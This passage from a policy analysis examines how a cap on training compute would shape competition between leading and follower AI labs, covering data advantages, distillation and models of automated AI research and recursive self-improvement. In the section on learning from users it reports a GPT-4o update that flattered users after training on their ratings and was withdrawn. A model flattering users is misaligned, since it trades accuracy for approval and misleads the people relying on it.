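| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Data to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
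| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

Raschka's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is the newest general estimate and one of the shortest. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but the report's figure agrees with Epoch AI's. The shorter estimates are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with a separate set of private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private testers may sometimes have used poorly hosted copies of open models. Epoch AI adds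 that closed labs don't always release their best work. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure because it hides which abilities the open models have matched.

How much of open models' lag behind closed ones would remain under a cap depends on how much of it comes from smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than ten times as much. On the Rosetta Stone paper's scale, tenfold compute is worth 0.39 units. Converted using the GPT-4 and GPT-5 ratings on both scales, and assuming the scales are linearly related, that is about 9 points on Epoch AI's index, where the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points.

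The difference in training compute could therefore account for nearly the whole gap, in which case the open labs' methods would be about as efficient as the leaders'. The conversion is rough, and the slopes of the separate Meta families would give 6 to 11 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the compute explanation. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, judged that the model cut the gap from six to nine months, a disputed figure, to perhaps three to five, and credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods.

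The open labs' efficiency probably comes partly from distilling models they couldn't have trained themselves. If distillation contributes a factor of three, and leaders stopped offering their best models under a cap, the leader would be three times as efficient at equal compute. That would add about 4 points on the index, half the present gap. The follower would be a year behind if efficiency tripled annually, and 2.4 years behind at the 1.57-fold annual rate that Patel and Han measured. The models would be closer in quality than today's, but followers would take longer to reach the leader's level. If distillation continued, both the quality gap and the delay could shrink to almost nothing.

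The effect of a cap also depends on its level. Most of today's large open models would already fit under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, while a model like GPT-5 would have to use less than a sixth of its estimated compute. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave room for the leader's runs to grow, and the gap would close only as fast as followers could afford runs of that size.

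## Proprietary data and user feedback at a fixed budget

Developers that release open models usually keep the training text and tasks private. When every lab has the same training budget, this data is one of the few things that can set their models apart. Whether it protects a leading lab depends on the kind of data, because rivals can buy some kinds, rebuild others, and often reproduce the data's effect by training on a finished model's outputs.

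### What labs hold and what a follower can get

Most pre-training text comes from scrapes of the public web, which any lab can make or download. Labs keep their filtering methods private, along with licensed archives, scanned books and synthetic text. A follower can license many of the same archives and scan the same books, but it has to develop its own filters by experiment, and the quality of its synthetic text depends on the models it can run.

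Labs hire professionals through agencies to write example answers, record how they reached them and draft marking guides. A lab then trains its model to imitate the answers, or uses the guides to score the model's own attempts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes advertisements for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill needs hundreds of experts or more. A follower can hire through the same agencies, or distil a model that already has the skill.

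A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace with a task and an automatic check, such as a copy of a travel site where the model must make a booking. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Specialist companies build environments for labs. A follower lab that distills the trained model gets the skill but not the environment.

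Usage data consists of the conversations, ratings and corrections that a lab collects from its customers. Labs can train on this data directly or study it to find their models' weaknesses. It is the hardest data for a follower to obtain, because the follower needs its own users.

The size of the data budget matters because money buys most expert work and many environments. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that AI labs pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year and forecasts more than $100 billion a year in data spending by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ryan Greenblatt*) that frontier labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

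Suppose the ratio is 10 and applies to research compute. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 would then imply $500 million for data, and MiniMax's $141 million would imply $14 million. At $100 an hour, OpenAI could buy 5 million hours of expert work and MiniMax 140,000. A per-run cap does not narrow this difference and could widen it. OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $480 million, and moving half of that money into data would have increased its assumed data budget by almost half.

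### How much text a capped run needs

The number of tokens in a run at the cap depends on how many tokens the lab uses per parameter. The table gives three ratios: 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022; about 400, which Epoch AI finds in recent open models; and 2,000. Patel and Han write in their Dwarkesh Podcast article that frontier models use up to 100 times the 2022 ratio, which gives the 2,000.

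| Cap (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 400 tokens per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 26 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 82 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 260 trillion | 580 trillion |

willdepue puts the stock of useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens, without giving a source. If that is right, a lab would run out of new public text at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ with 400, and at 2.7 × 10²⁶ with 2,000. Below a cap of about 10²⁶, then, owning more text gives a lab no advantage at any of these ratios. The conclusion is fairly robust at the lower caps. Even if the true stock were only 30 trillion tokens, it would be enough for any of the runs in the table's first row.

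Frontier models already train on so much text that people in the industry talk about running out. A low cap would make text plentiful again. At 10²⁴ FLOP and the 2022 ratio, a run needs only 0.6% of the estimated public stock, so a lab could discard more than 99% of it without repeating any text. In today's large runs, according to Patel and Han, filtering that hard forces the lab to repeat the remaining text dozens of times and produces a worse model than training on more text of lower average quality.

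A private collection also makes up a larger share of a training run when the cap is low. A million books of about 130,000 tokens each contain 0.13 trillion tokens. At the 2022 ratio, that is 7% of the text in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 0.7% at 10²⁶. But the books would help the leader only if they were better than the best 0.6% of public text, which any follower able to find it can also use.

Finding that text is a research problem. Patel and Han found larger gains from better text than from better training recipes, but most of their collections were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the gain came mainly from better selection. One of the newer collections, UltraFineWeb, uses a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Any lab can train such a classifier, though a lab with more chips can test more versions of it. Patel and Han did not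 test expert work, synthetic text or new private sources, so their result doesn't measure how much private data is worth.

A cap that counts post-training would also limit how many environments a lab could use. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at each task, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, so one task takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's treaty draft allows for further training of an existing model would cover about 12,000 tasks. A leader with 100,000 environments would have to cut the attempts per task to use them all, and would gain more from better environments than from additional ones.

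### Learning from users

A lab with many users can use their data to improve its product, which attracts more users and produces more data. This loop could protect a leader even when its rivals have the same training compute and equally good methods.

For years, labs have trained models on what users write. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that customers had sent to its earlier models. In spring 2025, it updated GPT-4o using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the new reward had weakened an existing one that had limited flattery. More feedback doesn't always improve a model, because people sometimes rate pleasing answers above correct ones.

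Labs can train on some customers' data more freely than others'. In 2025 OpenAI trained on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, but excluded business customers' data by default. That August, Anthropic began asking consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats, and exempted commercial customers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a promise never to train on the customer's data as the winning sales pitch to companies. The leading lab therefore learns least from people who use its models for specialised paid work, whose records would probably be the most valuable.

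Economists have studied when such a loop keeps rivals out. In the model of Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, an incumbent I and an entrant E sell competing products over many periods. Each product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any customer data and f(N) is the value added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. The firms set their prices, all customers take the better deal, and the winner gets that period's data. The entrant wins if

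s_E − s_I ≥ Δ,

where

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

Δ measures the incumbent's advantage from data. It is the average difference between what the incumbent would learn if it won every period from now on and what the other firm would learn if it won them all instead. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later periods.

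For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and each of the first ten periods of sales adds one unit of value, while later periods add nothing. An incumbent that has finished learning is then ten units ahead of an entrant that has no data. But Δ is only 4.1, because the entrant will sell below cost at first to get the data. The entrant can win with a product that is otherwise 4.1 units better. If learning stops after three periods, Δ falls to 0.6. If instead the entrant's algorithm draws twice as much value from each of the ten periods, Δ is −1.7 and the entrant wins even with an otherwise equal product.

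A head start in data can matter less than how fast each firm can still learn. If a cap on the training budget limited how much a model could learn from its users, learning would stop earlier and followers could catch up more easily. Nobody has tested whether a cap would do this.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright explain that an advantage from customer data lasts only if the data adds a lot to the product and keeps doing so. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first to sell one, now has strong competitors. Data stays valuable for longer where rare cases matter, as in self-driving cars, whose makers need far more data to get from 99% accuracy to 99.99%. AI agents that carry out long tasks look more like self-driving cars, because one uncommon mistake can ruin hours of work.

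For proprietary data to give a company a lasting advantage, rivals must also be unable to copy the resulting improvements or find a substitute for the data. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice, but after developers trained systems on existing speech databases, many companies could offer good recognition without long records from their own customers. A chatbot's improvements are even easier to copy, since anyone with access can collect its answers and train on them.

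The data also has to fit the task. Dennis Mortensen was asked whether Google's email and calendar data threatened his scheduling company, x.ai. He replied that Google had no relevant data, because none of it recorded an automated agent negotiating with a person. A lab with billions of chat conversations may also have few records of an agent doing an accountant's work from start to finish.

An assistant that only remembers each user's own preferences gives its users a reason to stay, but it doesn't become more attractive to new ones. For that, learning from one customer has to improve the product for others. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winner earns more when learning carries over between users. Combining the two kinds of learning protects the incumbent most, because customers then want to join the product they expect others to choose. Forcing the incumbent to share its data can leave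 customers worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to win customers with low prices now.

This theoretical model fits AI labs imperfectly, because one firm wins every customer in it, while in practice several labs sell similar products. Hagiu and Wright cite evidence that internet search results improve with more data on earlier searches. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, they say that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in. The OECD finds that the market for large AI models has been dynamic over the past three years but warns that incumbents could become entrenched, and it names data as one of the concentrated parts of the industry.

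### Whether data protects a leader

Patel thinks data has driven most recent progress and that this is why followers catch up so quickly. They can distil the effect of good data from a public interface, but can't extract a lab's hyperparameters, training tricks or small changes to architecture that way. If those had mattered most, he argues, open models would trail by more than four months.

If he is right, data is the most important input and also one of the least protective. But his argument depends on access to the leader's best model, which the leader can withhold. The short lag also doesn't prove that data is responsible, because the difference in training compute could account for nearly all of the lag.

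Others expect private data to increasingly separate labs. willdepue argues that compute is a commodity because every lab buys the same chips, and that frontier models have been similar because labs trained them on largely the same internet text. On this view, models should diverge as labs turn to exclusive data. willdepue sees an early sign of this in OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, and credits dedicated teams that collected data and built tasks for each field. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* also argues that having the right kind of data matters more than having a large amount of user data, but concludes that this weakens the technology giants' advantage.

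Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, also argues that data is important. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Beren attributes almost entirely to its training data. That data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Qwen3 had more data as well as better data, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects, and some of the improvement may apply only to tasks like those in the benchmarks.

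Greenblatt doubts that expert work is the limiting factor, at least for AI research. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because labs know better which ones to build and AI systems now do much of the building. He also counts better filtering of web text as an algorithmic improvement, since researchers can achieve it by experiment without paying experts.

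Patel replied that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as oil does in an economy that spends only 1.5% of its output on it. He also pointed to a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Greenblatt thought that high prices proved little when labs spent many times more on compute. Both could be right, because total spending does not show how much an additional dollar of data would add. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, credits major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning, which fits Greenblatt's view better.

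If Greenblatt is right, the leading lab's advantage under a cap comes partly from what its staff know and partly from the chips it uses to run its models to build environments. Employees who leave can take their knowledge with them, but the lab keeps its chips.

### Data that AI systems make for themselves

Forethought asks whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software without additional chips. It separates three shortages: too little data of a kind labs already have (quantity), data that shows a skill at too low a level (quality), and no data on a skill at all (coverage). It dismisses quantity as an obstacle because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment and better methods need less of it.

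Data quality is harder to improve. Labs have so far done it by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought calls the limit of this approach the "human-quality ceiling". To go beyond it, AI systems have to produce better examples than any that exist, either by thinking for a long time about each one or by setting hard problems and checking the answers. The second method is possible today because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

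Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, but no such material would exist for a design that an AI system had just invented. Developers would have to generate it or find ways for models to learn from much less. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

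Under a fixed training budget, the leader's data advantage depends on whether it needs better data than human experts can produce. If experts can produce the data, a lab with money can buy it, but rivals can hire the same experts. Data beyond that quality comes from long computation by strong models, so a lab with more chips can make more of it and doesn't have to sell it. Human experts would then no longer limit the leader's advantage.

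Forethought is confident only about the period after AI systems can match human AI researchers. It concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay that point, because labs have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. It also largely assumes that AI systems can produce useful data. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports a more limited claim by Shuchao Bi, a researcher at Meta. Bi says that learning from environments works well where a perfect simulator exists, as in coding and mathematics, but not in biology or experimental physics, where simulations are missing or too unrealistic.

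Much of the remaining data belongs to companies that may refuse to share it, because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in any one job, so collection would be fast if people cooperated. It suggests that a lab could buy a company's data at a high price, or train a separate model that only that company may use, which would help the customer without improving the lab's general model. A reader of willdepue's essay expects most large companies to forbid labs from keeping their data and to switch suppliers if they suspect cheating.

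### Evidence that could settle it

The easiest way to test whether private data protects leaders is to compare performance gaps across fields. If it does, followers should be furthest behind in work that leaves few public records and is hard to check automatically, such as accounting or legal advice, and closest in coding and mathematics. willdepue expects frontier models to be as good at accounting as at software once labs have equal coverage of both. Existing figures for open models fit the private-data explanation only loosely. Open models trail further on cyber tasks than on a general index, but closed labs' restrictions on hacking and their larger training runs could also explain that.

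A better test of Patel's account is what happens when access to leading models changes. When a leader keeps a new model private for a year, followers should make little progress on the skills that first appear in it if he is right. If they match those skills anyway, the data behind them was easier to rebuild than he thinks.

Patel and Han propose comparing what labs spend on data suppliers with what they spend on compute and researchers. If data's share of spending kept rising after run sizes stopped growing, that would suggest that labs valued extra data more than extra experiments. It wouldn't show that any advantage from the data lasted, because a lab might have to keep paying just to keep up with competitors.

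Greenblatt suggests an experiment that comes closest to conditions under a cap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 would build two post-training pipelines. One would use current methods, internet data and a tiny amount of expert work, and the other would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert work. He predicts the first would do quite well. He admits the result would be hard to interpret, since Mythos 5 might not be able to produce a model more capable than itself. In that case, a good score might mean only that the new model had copied skills Mythos 5 had acquired from expert data.

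## AI systems that do algorithmic research

Greenblatt proposes an experiment in which an AI system does the work of a research team. Labs have begun to use their models this way, as agents that write code, run trials and analyse the results. Better models do more of the research, which makes training more efficient. The lab can then train a model that is either more capable or cheaper to run. Either way, it has more research labour and can repeat the cycle.

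A per-run cap limits only one step of this loop, the training run. The agents run on the rest of the lab's chips. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 10% utilization, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second produces 500 tokens per second, enough for ten agents that each write 50 tokens per second. If the two labs in the earlier example, with 100,000 and 2,000 research chips, each give a tenth of them to agents, the leader runs 100,000 agents and the follower 2,000. If better methods let a model half the size do the same work, both numbers double without new chips or a larger training run.

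People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several stages of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the full form for systems that can build their own successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, asks whether capabilities would keep accelerating if staff and chips stopped growing. Full automation wouldn't guarantee that, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even automated researchers slow down. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by four economists and AI researchers, describes the outcome as a contest between the speedup from automating research and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

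### The threshold

The growth equation used earlier for two competing labs, dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β), can include the loop. Suppose that agents do all the research on a fixed fleet of chips, and that doubling training efficiency A doubles the amount of research R that they do. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where c depends on the size of the fleet, λ is the effect of extra research, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that the returns to research r = λ/β exceed 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, growth fades, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

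Eth and Davidson give the example of one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The times for all the doublings, continued without end, add up to eight months. Efficiency would then be infinite, though real systems would reach some limit first.

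In a more realistic example, Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A fizzle can therefore begin with very fast progress. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. They assume that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work, and say that accounting for duplication would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth. The estimates of r best suited to a lab at the cap were between 0.3 and 1, which would mean a fizzle.

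### What a three-month head start is worth

If two labs have equal fleets and learn nothing from each other, a follower that automates its research three months after the leader, from the same starting point, will follow the leader's path three months behind, whatever the value of r. The leader's efficiency lead equals its growth over the latest three months, so the lead widens if growth is accelerating and narrows if growth is slowing. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes one month.

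| Months since the follower automated | Lead if r = 0.7 | Lead if r = 1 | Lead if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3× | 8× | 11× |
| 3 | 2.6× | 8× | 55× |
| 12 | 1.5× | 8× | No finite value |

If r stays at 1.2, the equation gives the leader infinite efficiency about six months after the follower automates, so it must become inaccurate before then. As efficiency approaches its ceiling, r falls and the follower begins to catch up.

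If the fleets differ in size, the leader can keep an advantage even in a fizzle. For r below 1, the ratio of the two labs' efficiencies approaches

(K(leader) / K(follower))^(r/(1−r)),

where K is the number of chips that run agents. With ten times the chips, the leader ends up about 3 times as efficient if r is one-third, 10 times if r is 0.5 and 215 times if r is 0.7. When people did the research, ten times the input gave leads of 2.2, 3.2 and 5. Automation magnifies a difference in chips because each efficiency gain also increases the amount of research that the same chips can do.

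A lab with more chips can also overtake one that automated its research earlier. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, a lab that automates three months after a rival but has twice as many chips overtakes it within eight months of the rival's automation.

### Whether agents can replace experiments

So far the equation has left out the compute that research needs for experiments. Agents can propose many changes to a model, but testing which ones help requires training runs, and more reasoning doesn't produce more chips to run them on. This is the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, and Whitfill and Wu model when it holds. In their model, research combines experiment compute with human or automated labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

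If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the condition for accelerating growth is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour in research. With the two-thirds weight estimated earlier for OpenAI, the threshold is 1.5. If σ is below 1, adding labour without adding experiments eventually achieves almost nothing. Growth then accelerates only if improvements get easier to find as they accumulate, which means β is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human team of constant size would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

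The two estimates of σ are based on how labs responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, and they support opposite conclusions. Counting compute in FLOP gives 2.58, while counting it in near-frontier experiments gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is effectively zero.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In the second specification, σ stayed close to zero or below it. In the first, restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowered σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. They note that if the first specification were right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed σ, but doing so lowered the estimate to about zero. The second specification has weaker data, though,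 because it uses a fixed ratio of research to training compute.

Under a per-run cap, the two specifications take the same form, because the number of near-frontier experiments then depends only on a lab's research chips. The remaining dispute is over the value of σ. If it is near zero, a lab with few chips improves about as slowly with excellent agents as with ordinary ones.

Eth and Davidson accept that experiments would slow progress but suggest ways around the limit. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a lab could do more of them on the same chips. This helps less in Whitfill and Wu's model, where better algorithms improve a test and the AI model it is meant to imitate in the same proportion. Under a cap stated in FLOP, a full-size test takes the same chip time however efficient its methods are, so the workaround helps only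 if smaller tests predict the results of cap-sized runs. Agents could also choose and design experiments more carefully, which is one reason to expect σ to be above 1.

Eth and Davidson consider another obstacle, the time needed to train each new generation of models. A low compute cap shortens that time for a lab with many chips. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the example follower could start using a new model trained at the cap only two or three times a year, even if its agents were identical to the leader's.

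Scale-dependent methods may also have made estimates of r too high, in which case an explosion at fixed compute is less likely. Forethought points out that the opposite could also be true, because a loop that began after training runs had grown to 10³² FLOP might find many methods that don't work at 10²⁷. A cap near today's frontier would keep labs from reaching that scale, so the first possibility is more plausible under such a cap.

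### Tasks that agents can't do

A second possible brake is work that still needs people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to models that combine all research labour into one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many interdependent tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

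Growth accelerates without limit only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by people limit growth. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the population of automated researchers doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1.

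Tadepalli measures efficiency by how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score falls, because that determines how many agents a given amount of compute can run. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and lab staff about 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. He estimates from the human completion times of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

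The efficiency ratio is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and the figure used to calculate it is a poor fit for a lab at the cap. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress. Three are roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which is the part of the MIT team's estimate that doesn't depend on run size, is about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade quickly. But that estimate covers training, and the number of agents depends on the cost of running models, which could keep falling for other reasons. Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, so his results don't address Whitfill and Wu's objection.

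To fit the case of a cap, he counts only the 46% of growth in task horizons that came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs. If only the software growth continued, horizons would double in about nine months instead of a little over four.

Agents may also speed up only some parts of training, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose that two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and agents cut one's use by a factor of ten. Total compute falls by only 45%, and further improvements to that process can't bring the reduction above 50%. Agents probably do best where they can check results easily, as in speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic. If kernels now use half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double their speed. Faster kernels also don't reduce the number of operations in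 a run. Under a cap stated in FLOP, they let a lab finish runs and experiments sooner, but they don't make the best permitted model better.

### What the labs reported in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its research that AI systems do. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic divided the work of developing its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far each was automated. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision.

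That doesn't mean that Anthropic's research moves 26% faster. Tadepalli's model gives the most that research could speed up if AI systems did a share α of the tasks at no cost:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another. At his value of 0.61, a share of 26% allows at most a 2.2-fold gain in research capacity. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, the maximum is 1.35-fold. This agrees with Anthropic's own assessment in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that staff now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

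OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By this definition, the system adds labour to a research programme but doesn't run it. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's post also describes how its researchers use coding agents.

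Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already self-sustaining, which requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the returns to research, r, which they set at 1 because, on their figures, efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. The second is the number of points that better training methods add to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is the percentage by which one more index point raises research effort, which therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, they estimate that this percentage has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

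The conclusion depends on the rate of efficiency progress. The table keeps their other numbers and changes only that rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Research gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han, fixed small runs) | 0.41 | 37% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 9% is already enough. If it improves at the rate Patel and Han measured at a fixed budget, the nearest match to a cap, the effect of AI on research would have to be about four times as strong. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. In a METR (2026) note, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

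Estimates of how much faster staff work speeds up overall progress differ even more. Anthropic's staff reported being roughly four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that about a fivefold speed-up of research labour would be enough. If progress rises as a power of labour, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of 0.19 and Redwood's implies 0.43. With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if the exponent exceeds β. Both exponents are below the β of 0.48 measured for the chess program Stockfish, though Redwood's is only slightly below it and a chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model.

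Nearly all of these figures come from the labs. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks in its index, and because it published only aggregate shares, Tadepalli couldn't use the index in his estimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Survey answers and lines of code are easy to collect, but neither measures how much better the next model is. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Cunningham and colleagues would most like labs to publish how fast their training efficiency grows, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. OpenAI said in July 2026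 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share, so outsiders can't tell whether agents now use a large part of its chips.

### Whether followers can use the same agents

A lab can have AI systems do research for it without building the best model. It can pay another company for access to agents, or run a model with downloadable parameters on its own chips. Prime Intellect's agents in the speedrun contest show that this kind of research isn't confined to the leading labs.

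If the leader and a follower had access to the same agents, the leader would still be ahead. If agents multiply both labs' research input by ten, the ratio of the inputs stays the same, and so does the long-run lead. Agents would remove one of the leader's advantages, though, because a follower that can't match the leader's salaries could rent agents that are just as good at research. The leader would still have more chips for running experiments and agents. In the last of Anthropic's scenarios, full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder.

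The leader could also keep its best agents for itself. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and the task horizons METR measures have been doubling about every four months, so a follower using open models would have agents with roughly half the leader's task horizon. By Tadepalli's estimate, this would leave about 2.5 times as much work for people. If the leader's agents left 10% of research tasks to its staff, the follower's would leave 25%. With equal staff and unlimited chips, the leader's maximum research output would be 2.5 to 10 times the follower's, depending on how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others.

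Whether withholding agents is worth the lost sales depends on the same σ that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. If thinking can replace experiments, the best agents are the scarcest input, and a leader has good reason to keep them internal. If it can't, a follower with better agents would soon run out of chips to test the agents' ideas, so the leader gives up little by selling access. Sales also contribute to a slower feedback loop that a per-run cap doesn't limit, in which better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips run more agents and experiments.

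Outsiders would have trouble seeing a lead of this kind. Public comparisons cover released models, so a lab that used its strongest agents only for its own research would appear only as far ahead as the models it had released. Its lead would become visible only when a later model, trained under the same cap, did much better than its rivals'.

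## Formula One under frozen engines and capped budgets

AI labs have not yet competed under a binding cap, but Formula One teams, which design their own cars, have raced under limits on development for most of the past twenty years. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs the sport, has at various times stopped manufacturers from improving their engines and limited teams' spending and testing.

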